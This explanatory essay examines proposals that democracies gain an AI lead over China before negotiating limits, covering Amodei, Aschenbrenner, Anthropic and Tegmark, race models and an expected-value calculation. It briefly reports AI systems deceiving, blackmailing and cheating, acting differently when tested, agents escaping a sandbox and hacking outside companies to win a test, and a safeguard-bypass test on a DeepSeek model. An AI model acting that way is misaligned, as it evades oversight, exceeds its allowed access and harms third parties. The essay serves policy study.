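# Proposals that democracies should win the AI race first and negotiate limits afterwards

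## What does it mean to race first and restrain later?

The race-then-restrain position is that democracies should first gain a large lead over authoritarian states in artificial intelligence (AI), then use it to slow down, make the technology safe, or bargain for limits on it. In practice, the democracies are the United States and its allies, and the rival is China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In 2024 he named one version of the position the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" (quoted on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular)). Leopold Aschenbrenner had published another version, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, earlier that year.

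Supporters of this position think that the technology they want democracies to build first could be catastrophic. Amodei's "powerful AI", for example, would outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a workforce might do what its owner wants, with large consequences for everyone else, or it might not, and each possibility is a separate reason for urgency.

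### The two urgencies

The risk of losing control of AI is a reason to go slowly. Loss of control means that AI systems come to pursue aims their developers did not intend, at a point when nobody can correct or stop them any more. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Amodei likens the process to growing something rather than building it, and the results have included deception, blackmail and cheating. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that training may leave unintended aims in place because trainers reward a system for what it does and mostly cannot see why it does it, and many different aims produce the same good behaviour. Current systems can also often recognise when they are being tested, and they sometimes act differently when they are.

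In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Misuse is another reason to go slowly, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon.

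The timing is tighter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which can then do the next round faster. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Amodei judges that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If capabilities compound, safety researchers have to keep up with models that improve faster and faster. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two to get models to pursue the right aims before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

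The second urgency is a reason to hurry. An authoritarian government with powerful AI might make its rule permanent or extend it abroad, an outcome called authoritarian lock-in. At home, a dictator needs soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. Machines that could read every message, pick out the disloyal and fly armed drones would remove that check. Abroad, the worry is again recursive self-improvement. The country with the best AI can use it to build the next generation, so its advantage may grow until nobody can catch up. It would then have a decisive lead, one large enough that its rival could no longer stop it from setting terms. Amodei also thinks lock-in could happen without conquest, in a world of several blocs where each government uses its own powerful AI against its own population.

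Democracies risk giving China the lead if they stop to make their AI systems safe while China carries on, but going as fast as they can leaves less time to find out whether their own systems are under control. Semafor, reporting on Amodei's January essay, summarized the problem by saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would be safer if they held back together, but any party that holds back alone loses out. Among American companies, the usual remedy is a law that binds them all. Amodei pointed out in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that no authority can bind both the United States and China in this way. He favoured trying to cooperate with China but doubted that much would come of it without truly convincing evidence of danger.

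### How a lead is supposed to help

The race-then-restrain position tries to meet both demands, one after the other. In an example Amodei gave ChinaTalk, the United States is two years ahead. It could spend six months making sure its systems are safe and still be ahead, by 18 months if China's pace has not changed. Those six months are the safety buffer, the part of the lead that the leader can give up while staying in front. Evenly matched rivals have no buffer, so if one of them spends a month on safety, it falls a month behind.

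Democracies can extend their lead by speeding up, but as Amodei concedes, this uses up the time that the lead should give them to be careful. The alternative is to slow the rival down, which depends above all on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. More compute has made models predictably better for over a decade. It is also physical and expensive, so a government can restrict it far more easily than an idea.

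Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to named countries. The American rules of 2022, for instance, capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The chipmaker Nvidia then made the H800, a chip with slower connections that fell within the cap, and sold it to China until the government tightened the rules in 2023. Amodei expects some smuggling, in the tens of thousands of chips, but thinks controls can prevent the purchase of a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

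A lead in the AI race can be measured in compute or in months of research progress. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and regards it as more important than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and so make faster progress.

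### The argument in six premises

Its advocates do not usually set the argument out step by step. It seems to need the following premises.

1. Very powerful AI is near. This is false if progress stalls, or if such AI arrives so late that a lead gained now no longer counts.
2. It confers great power on whoever leads. This is false if nuclear weapons still deter the leader, or if rivals catch up before the leader can use its advantage.
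3. A close race makes everyone careless. This is false if developers who are neck and neck keep up their safety work anyway, for instance because the danger frightens all of them.
4. Democracies can gain a large lead. This is false if China stays close by stealing or copying models, smuggling chips or making its own.
5. The leader can spend the lead on safety or trade it for limits. This is false if safety takes longer than the lead lasts and the rival also refuses the terms.
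6. The leader will in fact do so. This is false if the leader, once ahead, carries on at full speed.

The rest of the argument determines what "near" has to mean in premise 1. Export controls provide a lead of a few years, since Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. Powerful AI has to arrive within that window for the controls to determine who gets it first. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Estimates have shortened quickly since then, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away.

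Premise 3 is the one that has been modelled mathematically. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did so in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model. Each team in a race has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds its rival's victory, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

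Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That gamble is worthwhile whenever *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the runner-up's expected payoff from losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to gamble. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. If *e* falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. In the model, then, a larger lead and a weaker dread of losing both allow more safety, and the race-then-restrain position relies on the larger lead. But capabilities are fixed at the start,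 so the model doesn't cover how a team builds a lead or how its rivals react while it does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports some evidence from people. In a laboratory game, participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports a version of premise 3, although being behind is not quite the same as being in a close race, and a large lead for one side leaves the other further behind.

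Premise 3 also fails in at least one model of a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. Racing can continue indefinitely when that risk is low, but not when it is high. Whether competitors show restraint therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology is and whether they can see each other's capabilities, since hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

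Premise 5 combines two different uses of a lead. The leader can use it to work on safety without the rival's cooperation, and even a modest lead allows some of this. Trading the lead for limits requires the rival's agreement, and a leader that wants to dictate the terms may need something close to a decisive lead. A trade also runs into the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Premise 6, unlike the others, is a prediction about what a government and its companies will choose to do, and it could be false even if all the earlier premises were true.

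### Three other positions

Advocates of an immediate pause give priority to the first urgency and, unlike those who would race first, refuse to make restraint conditional on being ahead. They typically doubt premise 5 or premise 6, or hold that an AI nobody controls would be no better if it were American. The proposal for a pause goes back at least to an open letter of 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He now calls for pacing, which means running frontier development below its maximum speed without halting it. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. People with quite different strategies can support pacing.

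Those who want to race without limits also aim to win, but they don't plan to negotiate restraints afterwards. The Trump administration has come near this position. Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down such work in the autumn of 2026 while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Supporters of racing without limits and supporters of race-then-restrain may want the same data centres this year, and possibly the same export controls. They disagree about what should happen once the lead is established, so they are hard to tell apart while it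 is still growing.

The remaining alternative is to negotiate while the two sides are roughly equal. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) describe the United States as choosing between a US-led project, in which democracies build superintelligence first, and a multilateral regime that includes China, with safety standards, verification and controls on compute. Rendall and colleagues lean the same way. They want the United States to pursue safety both on its own and with others, and they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. People who favor negotiating first can accept the first three premises in full. They disagree with those who would race first about whether a rival concedes more to an equal or to a stronger opponent, and therefore about whether to bargain before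 or after gaining a lead.

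## Who has proposed this, and what is the lead supposed to be for?

People who want democracies to gain a lead before they bargain have different uses for it in mind. The leader could set terms, deciding what other countries must do and conceding little itself. It could keep the lead as a safety buffer, which it can use without the rival's agreement. Or it could bargain for mutual limits, accepting restrictions on its own AI in return for restrictions on the rival's. The rival gives something up in the first case, the leader in the second, and both in the third.

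The main versions of this proposal appear in six texts from 2024 to 2026. Aschenbrenner wrote the earliest, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote four, and Anthropic published the sixth, *2028* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants governments to restrict, which is a reason to read the arguments in these last five texts closely, though it doesn't make them wrong. Most of the six texts describe more than one use for the lead, and negotiating mutual limits gets the least attention.

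### Setting terms

Amodei proposes the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He expects powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should also favour democracy or peace, since it would make propaganda and surveillance easier. He concludes that democracies need to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second aim is much more ambitious than self-defence.

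The strategy begins with a coalition of democracies securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses the resulting advantage to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to give other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more of the world joins, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off if they stop competing with democracies, so that they too receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

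Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor. He concedes that this would be very difficult, and would require AI companies and democratic governments to work closely together and judge the balance between incentives and pressure extremely well.

He took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which he said laid out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that the idea was gaining support among people in national security, AI safety and technology. He opposes it and argues in *The Hopium Wars* that only machines would win an American race against China. RAND has since published a quite different proposal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,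 Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. They say this strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

The entente bargain in Amodei's 2024 text gives democracies favourable terms but sets no limits on AI. The adversary gives up competing with democracies, and the other countries give their support. In return, the coalition promises to share benefits. It does not promise to slow down, to stop at some level of capability, or to let anyone inspect its systems. If every adversary accepted the bargain, the coalition could go on building more powerful AI as fast as before. The world might still be safer, because a leader without a close competitor would have less reason to hurry, but any slowdown would be a side effect that nobody had agreed to.

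Amodei's next essay on the subject, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), argued that export controls now mattered more, and it proposed no bargain. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost, which raised the question of whether the controls were worth keeping. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. He doubted that this balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while, and might make their lead durable through recursive self-improvement.

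In a footnote, Amodei adds that the goal is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. The essay never describes the leader slowing down or negotiating. It is a short piece about chips, so the omission may not mean much, but a reader who knew only this essay would think Amodei supports racing without limits.

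By June 2026 Amodei had given the coalition something like membership rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other and spread the benefits of AI faster, for instance by harmonising how they approve new medicines. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less naturally aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" governments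 that remained committed to repression.

This version does include limits on AI. Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate the safety rules he proposes for the United States in the same essay. Under those rules, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The United States would therefore be restricting its own leading developers.

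These rules would not restrict a country outside the coalition. Losing access to chips would slow China down, but China would have no obligation to test what it built with the chips it had. Amodei wants binding American rules now, not after the lead has grown, because he thinks the risks are already here. In this essay, then, democracies adopt limits while they are racing. The lead might make those limits easier to accept, but democracies would not use it to obtain limits from their rivals.

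### Keeping a safety buffer

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) gives more weight to safety. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects recursive self-improvement to become an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of AI progress into months and produces superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. During those months, people would have to keep deciding, often on ambiguous evidence, whether it was safe to build the next generation. He imagines a team that catches its system misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the misbehaviour stops. The team doesn't really understand what happened, but it continues because China has just stolen a copy of the model and is close behind.

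He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would almost certainly race through this period without stopping. With a healthy lead, "say 2 years", it could "cash in" part of the lead to get safety right. For example, he suggests it could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its compute from making AI more capable to alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

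The timing of that delay matters to his argument. Aschenbrenner wants to align systems that are only somewhat smarter than humans, then have millions of copies of them do the rest of the research, because he doesn't think people can work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. A pause before such systems exist would give researchers more time but not the assistants he thinks they need. This reason for going fast now and slow later has nothing to do with China, and it resembles Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. It also makes the value of the buffer depend on how good the assistants are. Aschenbrenner himself asks whether anyone could trust what these systems reported about alignment before knowing that they were aligned.

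Amodei made the safety buffer central in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he says, authoritarian countries would continue.

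He considers a "slight moderation" realistic, by the same reasoning as his earlier example of a two-year lead. Export controls would slow autocracies down for a few years at most, and democracies could "spend" that time building powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. When he gave the example to ChinaTalk, he admitted that the plan might be futile.

Amodei describes himself as generally a sceptic about international cooperation on AI, so a plan that doesn't need China's agreement suits him. But a two-year lead over China does not help an American company whose American competitor is two weeks behind, so he also wants a common legal framework for companies within the democracies. In the same essay, he writes that American policymakers had largely rejected both the kind of export controls he wanted and "judicious regulation", because there was so much money to be made. By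 his own account, the United States was not doing enough either to create the buffer or to make its companies use it, and eight months later he was calling for pacing.

### Bargaining for limits

Aschenbrenner goes furthest in describing an offer to China. He calls the hope for a safety treaty between evenly matched rivals "fanciful". He argues that governments that feared superintelligence would also realise that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good. Each would therefore be tempted to break the treaty with a secret crash programme and would expect the other to do the same.

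Aschenbrenner contrasts a treaty to hold back superintelligence with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by cheating. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would have been much less stable, because the first country to build a few would have gained a huge advantage. He thinks a superintelligence treaty would be unstable in the same way. This argument depends on a lead of only months being decisive. If a cheater's advantage took several years to become overwhelming, the other side would have time to notice and respond.

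Aschenbrenner would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win decisively, and then offer a deal to China and other adversaries, who would know that they could not win. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return it would get a nonproliferation regime, safety norms and a degree of stability. He would offer something to a rival that has already lost because a desperate government might otherwise make a last attempt to sabotage the winner by force. His model is again nuclear policy. The United States helped other countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, and American military power ultimately backed the arrangement.

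The two sides of this bargain would be very unequal. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage. A country in that position would hardly need to concede anything, and he writes about using the lead to enforce safety norms "on the rest of the world".

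Unlike the terms of the entente strategy, these are real limits on AI, but it's not clear that they are mutual. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, the United States would keep building it and everyone else would stop. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether the United States would accept any restriction on its own systems once it had won.

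His guarantee of non-interference is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei wants. In the 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to "win the information war", with services that autocracies could not block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he supports using democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

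The Chinese government would give up the race but keep its rule at home under Aschenbrenner's deal, while it could reasonably expect to lose both under Amodei's version. Some will think Aschenbrenner offers too much, since his deal would leave more than a billion people under a government with access to the benefits of superintelligence, which is one of the forms of authoritarian lock-in that Amodei fears. But democracies cannot promise to leave a government alone while planning to undermine it, and a proposal to "offer terms" is incomplete if it leaves open which they would do.

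Amodei describes some limits that would apply to everyone, but they don't depend much on a lead. He thinks the world might agree on restraint where AI could help people make biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Such an agreement would depend more on this shared fear than on the leader's bargaining power. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI for repression, such as large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. Democracies would start by firmly refusing to allow these abuses at home, which they could do with or without a lead, and then use that as a precedent for the taboo.

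### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives the most detail about the lead itself. Anthropic expects transformative AI, roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI, to have arrived by 2028. The paper describes two ways the competition with China might stand by then.

In the first scenario, American policymakers have tightened the controls on chips. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. When an American company produces a major new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The world economy depends on American AI, and Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The lead attracts more partners to the United States, and those partners help extend it. Democracies have "breathing room" to set the rules for frontier AI, and the United States has leverage to win Beijing's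 cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

In the second, policymakers have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this gap by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheaper models that are good enough.

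American models are ahead in both scenarios, so the good outcome differs from the bad one mainly in the size of the lead. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when it published the paper, which is close to the bad scenario. The paper therefore proposes widening the lead considerably within about two years.

Anthropic illustrates the stakes of such a lead with its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software by itself and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

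Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close partly by smuggling chips and partly by using chips in foreign data centres, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also rely on distillation attacks, in which a company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American developer, collects its model's answers, and uses them to train its own model. Anthropic asks governments to close the loopholes in the controls on chips and equipment, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. These measures would extend the lead but don't address what the leader should do with it.

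The paper nevertheless cites almost every purpose that anyone has suggested for the lead. Anthropic calls the lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also accepts the premise that a close race makes developers careless, and adds that governments in such a race would hesitate to regulate them.

In support, it cites evidence that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common technique for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

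These figures are a good reason to prefer that Chinese developers not win the race, but they are not evidence that a close race makes American companies careless or that a larger American lead would make Chinese companies more careful. In the laboratory game described earlier, players who were behind took more risks, which suggests that a larger American lead might make Chinese companies less careful.

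Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and claims that the prospects for productive engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The race-then-restrain position depends on this claim, because without it there is no reason to postpone bargaining until after the race. Anthropic does not support it with a historical case or a model. The reasoning seems to be that a country with a large lead has more influence and more to offer. That is plausible for trade in chips or access to models, but less obviously true of safety, where the leader also has to convince its rival that the danger is real and that its warnings are not just another way of keeping the rival behind. Engagement could also mean anything from a meeting of researchers to an agreement between governments that has to be enforced, and a lead might help with one and not the other.

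Anthropic did not include a scenario in which the United States has a large lead and loses control of its own AI, or one in which both countries agree to slow down. It also objects to calling the competition a race, since that suggests one side will eventually win for good. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. This may well be more realistic than Aschenbrenner's picture, but his deal depends on a moment when everyone can see who is going to win. Without such a moment, it's harder to know when the leader should stop extending its lead and start to negotiate.

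### What the proposals leave open

A complete proposal would specify how large the lead must be, which limits should follow, who should receive the offer, and when. The six texts' answers are as follows.

| Text | How large a lead? | Which limits on AI? | For whom? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | About 2 years | Nonproliferation and safety norms, without details | China and other adversaries | Once an American victory is clear |
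| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | A "clear advantage", possibly temporary | None; adversaries stop competing | A growing group of countries, with the worst adversaries last | "Eventually" |
| Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) | No figure; only the US and its allies have the most powerful AI | None | Nobody | Not stated |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | No figure; chip controls delay autocracies by a few years at most | Restraint on biological weapons; a taboo on AI-powered repression | All countries | Not tied to a lead |
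| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Not stated | The Chinese government and Chinese AI experts | Best while the US is far ahead |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | No figure | Mandatory testing; no AI-powered repression | Coalition members | From the start, with membership widening over time |

Only Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say how long the democracies' lead should be, and they agree on roughly one to two years. Neither derives the figure from what the lead is for. Choosing the size of a safety buffer requires estimating how long the safety work will take, while the lead needed to set terms depends on when China could no longer resist or catch up. There is no particular reason why both should come to about two years.

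Time spent on safety also reduces the lead available for setting terms or bargaining. In Amodei's example, the United States starts two years ahead, spends six months on safety, and has 18 months left. If it starts 12 months ahead, at the bottom of Anthropic's range, the same safety work leaves it only six months ahead, which is not far from the present lead that Anthropic wants to widen. A government that wanted to keep its bargaining power would have a reason to skimp on safety, even though safety was part of the case for getting ahead.

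Setting terms conflicts more directly with accepting mutual limits. The durable advantage that Amodei described in January 2025 comes from recursive self-improvement, so a leader that agreed to stop at some level of capability would give up its means of staying ahead. This may be why none of the six texts includes a US offer to slow down its own AI if China does too.

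## What is winning worth if control is unsolved or the winner is unchecked?

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Anthropic would use a lead differently, but they all think a democratic lead is worth having. Such a lead is only worth having if the leading country can control the AI it builds, and if its citizens can control whoever commands that AI.

### A race with no human winner

In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark argues that the leading country would not be in control. He thinks the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively once either builds it, rather than an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a slightly lower bar than Amodei sets for "powerful AI".

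Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or give it the right aims, so if they go as fast as they can, AGI will come first. His argument is the same whether that happens in 2027 or ten years later. Safety training doesn't reassure him, because it mostly teaches models not to say bad things, and a model could learn that while still having bad goals. He compares it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also thinks an American sprint would almost certainly lead China to sprint, and that both countries would cut corners. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother, rather than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

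He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and he doesn't believe companies that claim to be hiding one from their competitors. A company that lost the race would still much prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control, so it would have every reason to share its plan. The argument is good, but a company might withhold a safety technique that also made its models more capable.

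Noosphere89, one of several commenters on *The Hopium Wars* who took up the challenge, proposed training a system on a lot of data about human values before it becomes capable of deceiving its evaluators. Tegmark replied that this plan came with no proof and no numerical limit on the risk. He thought it would be crazy to hold AGI to a lower standard than jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. Noosphere89 thought several imperfect safeguards could be enough if they covered each other's gaps. The commenter might support requiring developers to show that their AI had less than a 1% chance of ending the world.

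Tegmark is right that developers should have to make the case for safety. But a lack of proof that people can control AGI doesn't show that they can't, and the race is a suicide race only if loss of control is nearly certain. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that loss of control could happen but think it can probably be avoided. So they disagree with Tegmark about how likely it is, which nobody can reliably measure.

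### If the alternative is permanent dictatorship

Someone might accept a serious risk of losing control if permanent authoritarian rule were even more likely. The commenter Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei thinks this way. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it, though Amodei has not given that second figure himself.

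Another commenter pointed out that such figures can mislead, because authoritarian lock-in can only happen if people stay in control of AI. The overall chance of lock-in is the chance that people keep control, multiplied by the chance of lock-in if they do. A low figure can therefore reflect doubt that people will keep control, rather than less worry about dictatorship. For example, two people might both think lock-in is 70% likely if people keep control. If one thinks people are 80% likely to keep control and the other thinks they are only 10% likely to, the first would put the overall chance of lock-in at 56% and the second at 7%.

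Tegmark answered that even someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is far more likely than extinction shouldn't build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thinks the same reasoning applies to China. Both countries could instead build what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. They would continue to deter each other, and neither would have a reason to attempt conquest.

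Under this proposal, each country would allow any AI tool that met its national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it was safe, as new drugs do. Tegmark doesn't think this has to begin with a treaty, since neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party would gain by letting a company build something that could overthrow it. Once they had acted at home, they would both want other countries to follow. He would accept a delay of a couple of decades, because he expects tool AI to provide most of the benefits in the meantime.

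One commenter objected that a government might knowingly risk losing control if it thought its rival would otherwise take over. Either country could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Tegmark's proposal therefore works only if each government can trust the other to apply its standards to everyone, which takes international cooperation, or if both are already convinced that nobody could control AGI. Neither condition held in 2024. Tegmark partly acknowledged this when he wrote that leaders in both countries had not yet understood what they stood to lose.

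It's also unclear which systems count as tools. Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, and a commenter complained that his strategy therefore amounts to "build AI safely". Another doubted that o1-preview, which OpenAI had just released, could come with the guarantees he wanted. The problem has become more serious now that AI models, as Amodei notes, write most of the code at the major AI companies. A strict numerical standard might now rule out systems that people use every day, so the tool strategy would mean giving up more than it seemed to in 2024.

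### An illustrative calculation

Tegmark has since described a growing split in the AI safety community between people who would race to superintelligence "safely", typically because they think someone will build it anyway, and people who would not race. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the best American strategy depends on how likely AI is to take over, how bad it would be if China won, and whether China would race even if the United States did not. The numbers in the following example are invented.

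Suppose a democratic success is worth 1, a loss of control 0, and an authoritarian win *v*. If the democracies race, they have an 80% chance of leading, and there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. If they go slower, those chances fall to 60% and 5%. Assume for now that the risk of losing control is the same whoever leads, and that a loss of control ruins everyone.

The expected value of racing is then 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), where the first 0.8 is the chance of keeping control and the brackets contain the average value of the two possible victories. The expected value of going slower is 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*).

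| Value of an authoritarian win (*v*) | Racing | Going slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.570 |
| 0.3 | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.760 |

Racing is better than going slower only if *v* is below about 0.32. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race. For example, someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be as bad as extinction (*v* = 0) should race, while someone who thinks it would be half as good as a democratic victory (*v* = 0.5) should go slower.

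Tegmark's argument is about the 20% risk of losing control by racing. If that risk were above about 29%, going slower would be better even for someone who set *v* at 0. At 90%, which seems closer to his view, racing would be worth only 0.08, compared with 0.57 for going slower. If going slower is much safer, fear of dictatorship can't justify a race that would very likely end in a loss of control.

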